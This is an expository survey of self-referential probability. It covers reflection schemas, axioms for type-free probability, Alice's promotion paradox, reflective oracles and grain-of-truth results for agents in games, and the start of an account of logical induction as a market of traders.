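The construction defines P with a formula of T's own language instead of a new symbol, which creates a problem for the third step of the Kakutani proof. T can now prove facts about the function that the formula defines. If it could prove that this function does not behave like some P, then f(P) would be empty. The formula therefore describes a two-part procedure:

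1. Search for a proof in T that the function does not have some finite pattern of values. If there is one, output a function with exactly that pattern.
2. If there is none, output a P that satisfies the schema.

If T is consistent, the search in the first part never succeeds. If it did, T could prove that the search had found a proof and that the function had the forbidden pattern, contradicting the proof. So T cannot rule out any finite pattern, f(P) is never empty, and the procedure reaches the second part. There it starts with a theory about a coherent function that satisfies the schema and extends that theory one sentence at a time. The oracle checks that each addition is consistent, and the procedure reads the values of P off the completed theory.

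This trick works by giving T almost no information about P. The post acknowledges that this makes it less useful for its main potential purpose, letting an agent reason about its own beliefs in detail. A commenter argued that the lack of information may be harmless, because an agent without firm false beliefs about itself could learn the facts by observation. A bounded reasoner, which has no oracle, can at best approach such probabilities through learning. The logical inductors in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, 2017) assign sentences like W probabilities that converge to the threshold.

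### Being right about the schema without believing it

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that a reasoner that satisfies the schema cannot give a positive probability to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies the schema. A short proof uses the sentence G.

Let C be the statement, in the enlarged language, that Pr is coherent and satisfies the schema. Suppose that C is true and that Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. By the schema, the statement "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1" has probability 1 according to Pr. This statement is equivalent to G, so by coherence Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1, which is a contradiction. So if C is true, Pr(⌜G⌝) is 1 and G is false. T can prove this implication, and therefore

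P(G) ≤ 1 − P(C).

But any coherent P that satisfies the schema has P(G) = 1, so P(C) must be 0.

According to the post, some coherent functions satisfy the schema and are certain of their own coherence. A reasoner with such probabilities has to be certain that it violates the schema. The post also mentions functions that are certain of C but don't satisfy the schema. The result ruled out a plan to strengthen a reasoner's trust in itself by conditioning on C repeatedly, gaining more reflective power each time. The reasoner could have done this if it gave C even a small probability, but it can't condition on C if C has probability zero.

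A weaker condition avoids this problem. It concerns expected values of quantities that the theory can define and bound. Let E[X] be the reasoner's expectation of a quantity X, and let E(⌜X⌝) be the corresponding term in its language. The condition is that

E[E(⌜X⌝)] = E[X].

The reasoner's expectation of its own expectation has to be correct on average, but the reasoner may be unsure of the exact value. For example, it could think its probability for W is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. W is true in the first case and false in the second, so P(W) is 0.5, which is also the average of 0.2 and 0.8. The condition allows this, although both values are wrong by 0.3. The same averaging condition defines Samet's invariant priors, but here it is applied to a language with self-reference.

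Christiano asked whether a reasoner could satisfy this condition and also be certain that it does. It can, and the proof again uses Kakutani's theorem. For each expectation function F, let d be its distance, on a suitable scale, from the nearest function that satisfies the condition. The proof maps F to the set of functions that expect the reasoner's expectations to equal F on average and that give the condition probability at least 1 − d. A fixed point of this map must satisfy the condition, so d is 0 and the reasoner is certain that the condition holds.

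The difficult step is to show that suitable functions always exist. The proof mixes two sets of beliefs. One, with weight 1 − d, is certain that the reasoner's expectations are H and that the condition is true. The other, with weight d, is certain that they are a function J chosen to make the average come out as F:

(1 − d) × H + d × J = F.

If H assigns a quantity the value 0.5, F assigns it 0.6 and d is 0.1, then J must assign it 1.5, which may be outside the quantity's possible range. The proof therefore uses a base theory that allows the reasoner's expectations to fall far outside the usual limits. This mixing cannot make the probability schema work, because that schema requires certainty about a narrow range of values, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. The fixed-point argument does not show how to compute the expectations, though *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*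 conjectures that its method extends to them.

### Axioms for self-referential probability

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, put the laws of probability inside the theory. "Type-free" means that Pr applies to sentences that themselves contain Pr. Their basic system, RKf, contains a theory of the rational numbers, including Peano arithmetic, and the following principles, where Pr(A) is short for Pr(⌜A⌝):

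- Pr gives a sentence at most one value, from 0 to 1.
- A purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is true.
- Pr(not A) = 1 − Pr(A).
- Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B), and this is at least as large as Pr(A) and Pr(B).
- From a proof of A, one may infer Pr(A) = 1, even if A contains Pr. This rule is called Necessitation.

RKf does not include the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true. A person can be rationally certain of something false, and combining that principle with Necessitation leads to a version of the knower paradox.

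RKf is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent with the addition of a modest principle of self-knowledge:

if Pr(A) = 1, then Pr(Pr(A) = 1) = 1.

To see why, take a sentence λ that is equivalent to "Pr(λ) is not 1", which is essentially G. Suppose Pr(λ) = 1. By the new principle, the statement "Pr(λ) = 1" also has probability 1. That statement implies that λ is false, and by Necessitation this implication has probability 1. So "not λ" has probability 1 and λ has probability 0, which contradicts the supposition. This proves that Pr(λ) is not 1, which is equivalent to λ, so λ is a theorem. By Necessitation, Pr(λ) = 1, so the system is inconsistent.

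The last step applies Necessitation to a conclusion that depends on the new principle, which is allowed only if the principle is an axiom. Cieśliński and colleagues therefore note that the proof does not rule out models of RKf in which the principle is true. Similarly, a reasoner can satisfy the 2013 schema but cannot be certain of doing so.

Several other principles about one's own probabilities fail too:

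| Principle added to RKf | Result |
|---|---|
| If Pr(A) = 1, then Pr(Pr(A) = 1) = 1 | inconsistent |
| If Pr(Pr(A) = 1) = 1, then Pr(A) = 1 | consistent |
| If Pr(A) < 1, then Pr(Pr(A) < 1) = 1 | inconsistent |
| If Pr(Pr(A) < 1) = 1, then Pr(A) < 1 | inconsistent |
| Pr(A given Pr(A) = r) = r, where defined | inconsistent |

The principle in the second row can be true even in a model where every sentence has probability 0, 1/2 or 1. It rules out one kind of mistake, being certain that one is certain of A without being certain of A.

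The last row is van Fraassen's Reflection principle with no time between the two credences. λ refutes this version, which van Fraassen considered uncontroversial. If "Pr(λ) = 1" had positive probability, then conditional on it, λ would have probability 1 by the principle, but probability 0 because λ is false whenever "Pr(λ) = 1" is true. So "Pr(λ) = 1" has probability 0. Since it is equivalent to "not λ", λ has probability 1, and by Necessitation "Pr(λ) = 1" also has probability 1, which is a contradiction. In this setting, the original principle, which is about later credences, has the odd consequence that a person whose credences won't change by tomorrow cannot be certain of that today.

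Necessitation lets RKf prove that any given theorem of RKf has probability 1. But neither RKf nor any consistent extension of it can prove the general statement that all of its own theorems have probability 1. Such a system proves that 0 = 1 does not have probability 1. If it also proved the general statement, it could prove that 0 = 1 is not one of its theorems, and therefore that it is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a consistent system could prove a conditional version, that each sentence has probability 1 given that the system proves it.

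Countable additivity also causes problems here. In a second system, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers up to n has it. This system is consistent but ω-inconsistent, which means that for some property, it proves separately for each number that the number has it, but also proves that some number lacks it. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend RKf, whose theorems can all be true of the ordinary numbers.

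### Why introspective agents can exist in Samet's models

Samet's introspective agent is always certain of its own beliefs, but this doesn't contradict these results, because Samet's models assign probabilities to events, which are sets of states, and have no diagonal lemma for events. The lemma guarantees a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below 0.3, but nothing guarantees an event of this kind.

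If an agent is introspective in every state, no event E can consist of exactly the states in which the agent gives E a probability below some threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.3. The agent gives E the same probability in every state where it has a given belief b, so E contains either all of those states or none of them. In each of those states, the agent is certain that it is in one of them. If E contains them all, the agent gives E probability 1, so they should not be in E. If E contains none of them, the agent gives E probability 0, so they should be in E. An agent that does not know its own beliefs can have an event like this. Samet's two-state agent gives state 1 a probability of 1/3 in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2, so state 1 is exactly the event that the agent gives state 1 a probability below 1/2.

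Even if a model excludes self-reference, the situation it describes can still contain it. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts an example from Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she cannot pretend. She will be promoted if and only if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below 1/2. The promotion is an ordinary event, but it depends on Alice's belief in the way that the argument above rules out. So no model of Samet's type in which the boss's rule always applies can make Alice introspective in every state.

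Campbell-Moore also argues that a language that bans self-referential sentences cannot properly express many ordinary claims, including general claims about probabilities. To say something about the probabilities of all sentences, for example, one must be able to refer to sentences as objects.

### Leaving some probabilities open

Campbell-Moore's alternative keeps the self-referential sentences but does not give all of them a definite probability. It extends Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which starts with sentences that do not mention truth and settles others in stages. Sentences like the liar are never settled. In Campbell-Moore's version, a sentence's probability can be an interval. Let π be "The probability of π is not at least 1/2", which has the same structure as Alice's promotion. The construction never settles π, so π's probability is the interval from 0 to 1. If a fair coin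 is about to land, "The coin lands heads or π" is true if the coin lands heads and unsettled if it lands tails, so the sentence's probability is the interval from 1/2 to 1.

Some laws of probability then fail, since even "λ or not λ" need not have probability 1 when λ is a liar sentence. Introspection still holds if one states it with a truth predicate, as Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) also does. Roughly, if it is true that a sentence has a given probability, the agent is certain that it has that probability. For sentences like π, there may be no true statement of their probability for the agent to be certain of.

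Another version represents the agent's beliefs as a set of probability functions, much like the credal sets of infra-Bayesianism. For example, the set might contain one function that gives π probability 0 and another that gives it probability 1. If the first described the agent, π would be true, which matches the second. If the second did, π would be false, which matches the first. The set is therefore a fixed point, although neither function is one on its own. Campbell-Moore presents this as a new argument for imprecise probabilities. A third approach keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities but produces an endless sequence of interpretations, none of which is clearly the correct one.

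### Whether rationality can require incoherence

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that a rational agent may have to violate the laws of probability. One of the usual arguments for those laws is that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whatever the facts are. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between an agent's credences and the truth values, counting true as 1 and false as 0. But in Alice's case the facts depend on her credences, so Caie holds that she should consider only how accurate each set of credences would be if she adopted it.

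If Alice's credences are coherent and her credence in the promotion is x, her credence in not getting it is 1 − x. When x is at least 1/2, she does not get the promotion and her inaccuracy is 2x², which has a minimum of 0.5 at x = 1/2. When x is below 1/2, she gets it and her inaccuracy is 2(1 − x)², which is always above 0.5. If she instead has credence 1/2 in the promotion and credence 1 in not getting it, she does not get it and her inaccuracy is only 0.25. These credences add up to 1.5, but by Caie's standard they are better than any coherent ones.

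Campbell-Moore shows that this standard can also require an agent to have negative credences, to give logically equivalent sentences different credences, and to be wrong about its own credences. The results also depend on which measure of inaccuracy one chooses. These consequences are good reasons to doubt the standard, which treats a belief like an action that one chooses for its effects. Campbell-Moore suggests that the agent should instead use its current credences to estimate the accuracy of the credences it is considering. If Alice's credence in the promotion is 1/2, the expected inaccuracy of a credence x is

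1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x²,

which is smallest at x = 1/2. By this estimate she has no reason to change it.

The other usual argument for the laws of probability is that incoherent credences expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In this case every credence does, coherent or not. Suppose Alice's credence that she will get the promotion is x, and she will buy or sell, for x dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if she gets it. If x is at least 1/2, a bookmaker sells her the ticket, she doesn't get the promotion, and she loses x dollars. If x is lower, the bookmaker buys the ticket from her, she gets the promotion, and she loses 1 − x dollars. Campbell-Moore concludes that Alice should not bet at the odds that match her credences. Since every credence exposes her to a loss, the loss cannot show that any particular credence is irrational.

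Alice's credence of 1/2 is still precarious, because if she knew that it was exactly 1/2, she could infer from the boss's rule that she won't get the promotion, and should lower it. The 2013 schema would let her keep it, because she would be certain only that her credence is extremely close to 1/2, and would think it as likely as not to be slightly below.

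## Predictors that include themselves among their hypotheses

The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning hold only if the prior gives positive probability to the truth, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Suppose a prior is a mixture in which each hypothesis μ has weight w(μ). If μ is true, the mixture gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability. By the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, the mixture's predictions then almost surely converge to those of μ, even for events that depend on the whole infinite future. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that this convergence does not require the world to stay the same over time, so μ can describe a world in which other agents are learning too.

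A reasoner that is part of its world has trouble meeting this condition, because a true description of that world includes the reasoner's own computations. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this problem by using incomplete hypotheses. It is harder to find a set of complete hypotheses that includes the reasoner itself.

### Best replies that are not on the list

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other in a repeated game. Such players have a "grain of truth" if each gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example in which this condition is easy to meet. In each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3/4 each and two defectors get 1/4 each, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each player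 believes that the other will cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever, but is unsure which round. The best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This is one of the strategies that each player considers possible, so both have a grain of truth.

The example depends on which strategies are on the list. If the list also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer on it. Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem, because a longer list changes the other player's beliefs, and that player's best reply may then be a strategy the first player's list lacks. Adding that strategy changes the first player's best reply, and so on. The players need lists that already contain the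 best replies to beliefs over those same lists, which is a fixed-point condition.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The set of all computable predictors includes every method of prediction that a program can carry out, but it is still not large enough. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why in a 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalize inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg presents the argument as a conflict between requiring a universal predictor to eventually detect every computable pattern and requiring it to be computable itself.

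For any computable predictor p of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence one digit at a time by computing p's probabilities for the next digit and choosing a digit to which p gives 1/2 or less. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, but p never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2.

For example, let p be Laplace's rule, which gives the next digit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1 after k ones in n digits. This probability starts at 1/2, and we choose 1 when there is a tie, so the first digit is 1. The probability of another 1 is now 2/3, so the second digit is 0, the less likely digit, and the probability returns to 1/2. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and Laplace's rule never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2. Another computable predictor could easily predict this sequence. As *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*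 notes, some computable predictor can learn any given computable sequence, but none can learn them all.

A mixture that gives every computable predictor a positive weight has a grain of truth for each, so it learns them all. But by Putnam's argument, the mixture cannot be computable. It therefore falls outside the class it mixes over, and a world in which someone acts on its predictions may fall outside that class too.

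The Solomonoff prior partly avoids this problem. Its class includes programs that may stop printing, and the prior itself belongs to that larger class, because a program can approximate its probabilities from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate all of these ratios from below. If one could, we could feed the predictor 1s until the approximation showed that it gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the predictor learns every computable sequence. We could then insert a 0 and repeat the process indefinitely. The resulting sequence is computable, but it contains infinitely many 0s, each with a predicted probability below 1/2, which contradicts the fact that the predictor learns every such sequence.

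A halting oracle doesn't help either, since whoever builds the sequence can use the same oracle. But Putnam's argument assumes that the builder can always find out which digit the predictor considers less likely, and with a different kind of oracle this is sometimes impossible.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. They cannot both predict each other, for the same reason that Wolpert's two inference devices cannot. If each tries to predict the other by running it, neither finishes.

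Their solution is an oracle that answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle. A machine M can compute, toss coins with any rational bias, and send queries to the oracle O. A query (M, p) asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M is certain to halt with an output of 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O must answer 1.
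- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O must answer 0.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, O may answer at random, with any chance of answering 1.

Different calls are independent, even if they repeat the same query. An oracle that obeys these rules for every query is reflective.

Let M be a machine that asks O whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of O's answer. Let r be the probability that O answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, O would have to answer 1 for certain, so M would never output 1. If 1 − r were below 1/2, O would have to answer 0 for certain, so M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2. M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the third rule applies and O may randomize.

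If M instead queries O with a threshold of 0.3, O must return 1 with probability 0.7, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The self-referential sentence W had the same solution.

A machine can use the oracle to estimate any probability. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle places this above 1/2, below 3/4, above 5/8, and so on, and each answer halves the remaining interval. If a query matches the exact value, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to that value either way. A machine cannot reliably detect that two probabilities are exactly equal, and the 2013 reflection schema has a similar limitation.

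Some machines may run forever without an output. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. In the extended definition, the oracle assigns M some value q between 0.2 and 0.5 and answers as if M output 1 with probability q, which divides the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs. Every machine then yields a complete prediction, so a program can list all the predictors by listing all the machines.

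### Why such oracles exist

The proof uses the same infinite version of Kakutani's theorem as the proof for the reflection schema. It works with two lists of numbers from 0 to 1. The first gives, for each query (M, p), a proposed probability that the oracle answers 1. The second gives, for each machine M, a proposed probability that M outputs 1. Here a "machine" includes the current contents of its memory, so after one step of computation it counts as a different machine.

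Given any pair of lists, Fallenstein and colleagues define which new pairs count as corrections of it. The new chance for (M, p) must be 1 if the old probability for M is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If they are equal, any chance will do. The new probability for M depends on its next step:

- If M halts with output 0 or 1, the new probability is that output.
- If M computes something and becomes the machine N, the new probability is the old one for N.
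- If M tosses a coin, it is the average of the old probabilities for the two machines M might become, weighted by the coin's bias.
- If M calls the oracle, it is the same kind of average, weighted by the old chance that the oracle answers 1.

The set of corrections to a pair of lists is never empty, and it is convex because each entry is either a fixed number or can take any value in an interval. The map from pairs to their corrections has a closed graph for the same reason as in the proof for the schema. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a pair that is a correction of itself. Induction on the number of steps shows that this pair's probability for M is at least the chance that M outputs 1 and at most the chance that M does not output 0. The pair's list of chances is therefore a reflective oracle.

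This proof gives no method for finding the oracle. Leike and colleagues supplied one by showing that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate it with estimates that eventually settle. The program lists all queries. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k queries a chance that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the machines involved for k steps to check for rule violations. It then looks for a slightly finer assignment that also covers the next query, and backtracks if there is none. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program backtracks to it only finitely often. The search can always continue because rounding off a reflective oracle gives an assignment that passes every check.

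### A mixture that belongs to its own class

Fix a reflective oracle O, and let the class contain the predictor that O yields for every machine. Give each predictor π a positive weight w(π), with the weights adding up to 1, and define the mixture

ζ(x) = the sum over all π in the class of w(π) × π(x),

where π(x) is the probability that π gives to the finite sequence x. If a program can compute the weights, a machine with access to O can estimate each π(x) by repeated halving, and so estimate ζ's prediction for the next digit to any precision. It can also output 1 with exactly that probability. To do so, it tosses coins to produce the digits of a random number between 0 and 1, and refines its estimate until it is clear which of the two is larger. So ζ belongs to the class.

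Putnam's construction now gives a machine D that queries O about whether ζ gives a 1 probability above 1/2, and prints the less likely digit. D is in the class, so ζ gives it positive weight. Suppose the class contains only D, with weight 0.1, and a machine that always prints 1, with weight 0.9. Then ζ gives a 1 probability of at least 0.9, so D prints 0. This rules out the other machine, and D's weight rises to 1. From then on, ζ's probability for a 1 equals D's probability of printing one. If that probability were above 1/2, D would certainly print 0, and if it were below 1/2, D would certainly print 1. The only consistent value is 1/2, so D's digits are fair coin tosses, and ζ correctly gives each digit probability 1/2.

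The full mixture has infinitely many other hypotheses, but the convergence theorem leads to the same outcome. Whenever the mixture's probability for a 1 differs from 1/2, D is certain to print the less likely digit, and the mixture's prediction is off by more than 1/2. If D is the true source of the digits, it almost surely exploits the mixture this way only finitely often.

The construction takes more work for a Solomonoff prior, whose weights add up to less than 1 and can only be approximated from below. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use the recursion theorem to build a machine Q that has its own text. Q asks the oracle how probable Q itself considered the digits so far, and uses the answer to scale its next prediction. It never has to run itself. The resulting predictor gives every sequence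 at least as much probability as the weighted sum does. Wyeth and colleagues thereby prove that the class has a dominant member: a predictor ζ in the class such that, for every π in the class, there is a constant c > 0 with

ζ(x) ≥ c × π(x) for every finite sequence x.

This is all that the convergence theorem requires.

### Games between such agents

A player's best reply must also be in the class, so prediction alone is not enough. An agent that estimates the expected payoff of each action and takes the better one might never finish comparing two equal payoffs. Fallenstein and colleagues settle the choice with one call to the oracle. If the expected payoffs of actions 0 and 1 are u₀ and u₁, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent considers a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is 1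 and action 0 if the answer is 0. With payoffs of 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle may randomize, which is fine because both actions are equally good.

When several such agents play each other once, they always play a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In matching pennies, each uses the oracle's random answers to show heads half the time. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

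Leike and colleagues extended this to agents that interact indefinitely and have to learn. They proved that the class contains an optimal policy for every Bayesian mixture whose weights a program can approximate from below. A Bayesian agent can therefore give positive weight to worlds that contain other Bayesian agents of the same kind. This solves the grain of truth problem for a class that includes every computable policy.

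A grain of truth does not ensure good play if the agents don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. Each has a "dogmatic" prior that makes it nearly certain that departing from a particular fixed policy will lead to zero reward forever. One agent follows a fixed sequence of moves and the other always shows the same side. Each could win far more often by exploiting the other, but neither risks experimenting. They accurately predict what happens, but they never see evidence that would correct their beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently.

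The main theorem of the 2016 paper therefore concerns agents that explore. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, drawing their hypotheses from the class of worlds that machines with the oracle can compute, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best reply converges to 1. This holds in every computable environment with several agents, and the policies are limit-computable.

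### The repeated game that Kalai and Lehrer studied

Kalai and Lehrer asked a different question about Bayesian players who know the game and do not explore for its own sake. Wyeth and colleagues show that the 2016 paper did not fully prove its claimed answer, and they supply the missing construction. Their theorem assumes an infinitely repeated game with computable payoffs. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees everyone's moves, uses the dominant strategy mixture ζ as their belief about each opponent, and plays a best reply to those beliefs. Then for every ε > 0, there is almost surely a time after which play closely resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. Players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian, contrary to what the 2016 paper said.

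Such players can learn to randomize, even though a Bayesian always has a best reply that involves no randomness. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up showing each side of the coin about half the time. They randomize only because the two sides seem exactly equally good to them.

Earlier impossibility theorems suggested that nothing like this could work. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can have four particular attractive properties at once. One of them is that for every randomized strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves to which the randomized one gives at least some fixed probability. The oracle class lacks this property because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about which move the t-th machine on the list is more likely to make, and then makes the other move.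 Every deterministic machine on the list therefore differs from this strategy in some round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered payoffs that vary by tiny random amounts. In matching pennies, heads and tails then never seem exactly equally good, with probability 1, so rational players do not randomize. If the players could predict each other, each would exploit the other's predictable moves, so they must fail either to learn or to act rationally. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their payoffs are computable and because the oracle can settle the outputs of non-halting machines in ways that make two values exactly equal. Their convergence theorem depends on these exact ties, which small disturbances would destroy in any real game.

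### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents so far are uncertain about everyone's strategy but their own. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent that combines the Solomonoff prior with optimal planning. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions with a mixture over possible policies instead of planning them, and picks the next action that leads to the best result if those predictions are right. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's actual policy was among the ones it considered, but did not construct a set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the oracle class is such a set.

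Meulemans and colleagues remove the boundary between the agent and its environment. Each hypothesis in their framework is a "universe", a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent's own action is then evidence about which universe it is in. If it plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, cooperating is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so the agent cooperates, whereas both players defect in the Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's beliefs about its own policy and about its environment depend on each other, whatever reference machine defines the prior. Roughly, this is because a shorter program can describe a universe if the agents in it resemble each other.

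They construct a class of universes with a grain of truth in two ways. One uses an ordinary reflective oracle. The other uses a new oracle that answers questions about ρ, a mixture over all universes that consult the new oracle. They call ρ a reflective universal inductor.

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does machine M output 1 with probability above p? | Does ρ give the next digit b a probability above p? |
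| Non-halting machines | the oracle divides their missing probability between 0 and 1 | their missing probability adds nothing to ρ |
| Priors | agents can have different ones | all agents share the prior in ρ |
| Calls to the oracle | no limit | a limit for each output digit, set before the first call |
| Planning | over an infinite future | approximate, over finitely many steps |

The new oracle provably exists for every prior that gives each machine a positive weight and that a program can approximate from below. In any universe of the class, ρ's predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities. It is unknown whether each prior has only one such ρ.

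Agents that use the ordinary reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future and still belong to the class, provided their shared environment also runs on a machine with that oracle. For every ε > 0, there is then a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in an approximate subjective equilibrium, meaning that each agent's policy is nearly optimal under its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to everyone else's. Agents that use the inductor converge in a similar sense if they look further and further ahead over time and their errors in comparing actions shrink to zero.

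An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead may never converge to the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even if it has a grain of truth and learns to predict itself correctly. Meulemans and colleagues prove this by constructing a computable environment and a Solomonoff prior for which it happens. Their proof builds on the dogmatic priors from the matching pennies example. It also covers Self-AIXI, which looks only one step ahead, and disproves a conjecture of Catt and colleagues.

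### What the oracle leaves open

No program can compute a reflective oracle, or even approximate its probability of answering 1 to within 1/3. If one could, a deterministic machine could run it to work out the oracle's answer about that machine and then do the opposite, as the contrary program does.

A bounded reasoner can at most run the search for a limit-computable oracle and use its provisional answers. The problem Sterkenburg raises for approximating the Solomonoff prior applies equally here. The reasoner has to stop approximating at some point to make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it again. If no program could make that decision, the method is no more usable than the original oracle.

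There are also many reflective oracles, and they give different answers. Suppose a machine M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the oracle's answer. The oracle can answer 1 always, never or half the time without contradiction. For a machine that never halts, the oracle's answers can reflect any output probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues show that, as a result, every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, though no single oracle works for all of them.

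The theorems about games assume that all players use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for one agent that predicts itself, since it can use the same oracle to model itself and its surroundings. But the choice of oracle can still affect the agent's beliefs much as a choice of prior would, and the framework has no prior over oracles.

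The framework also leaves the weights unspecified. The class contains a self-including mixture for every suitable set of weights, so membership of the class is no reason to prefer one set to another. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that using Solomonoff's weights replaces an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary choice of reference machine and code for describing machines. This choice can matter a great deal, since their agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead fails because of an unfortunate reference machine.

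## Learners that come to know their own beliefs

Although no program can compute a reflective oracle, or probabilities that satisfy the 2013 reflection schema, a program can start with poor beliefs about itself and improve them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that does this, called a logical inductor.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A logical inductor can instead give the statement a probability of 0.1 and revise it as it computes more.

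### Beliefs as prices

Each day the learner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. The price of a sentence A on day n, written Pₙ(A), is the learner's probability for A. The learner will buy or sell shares in A at that price in dollars, and each share is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover for a theory T adds to a list of proved sentences. If T is Peano arithmetic (PA), for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters by day n.

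The learner's opponents are traders. A trader is a program that takes the number n and outputs a strategy for day n. The strategy turns the prices through day n into orders to buy and sell. The program must be efficient, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of n, and the size of the orders must vary continuously with the prices.

The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, and on day n many are still undecided. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the holdings in every world that is plausible on that day. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything proved so far true. A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that

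no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader that buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the proof appears. After that, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end.

A trader can also profit from sentences that T never decides. Suppose T proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world once the proof of "A or B" appears.

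The new criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch book test. In the usual version, a bookmaker who knows a theorem can take money from anyone who doubts it, so only someone who knows every theorem is safe. The new criterion allows the learner to lose money, as long as no efficient strategy with limited risk can win an unlimited amount.

### Setting the prices

Traders see the day's prices before they trade, but the learner has to choose prices that leave them no profit. A fixed point resolves this circularity. For a single trader, let t(A) be the number of shares of A it would buy at the current prices, with a negative number for sales. Now adjust the price of every sentence it trades by the rule

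new price of A = old price of A + t(A), cut off at 0 and 1.

The trader's orders vary continuously with prices, so the adjustment does too, and by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0, and neither kind of trade can make a profit.

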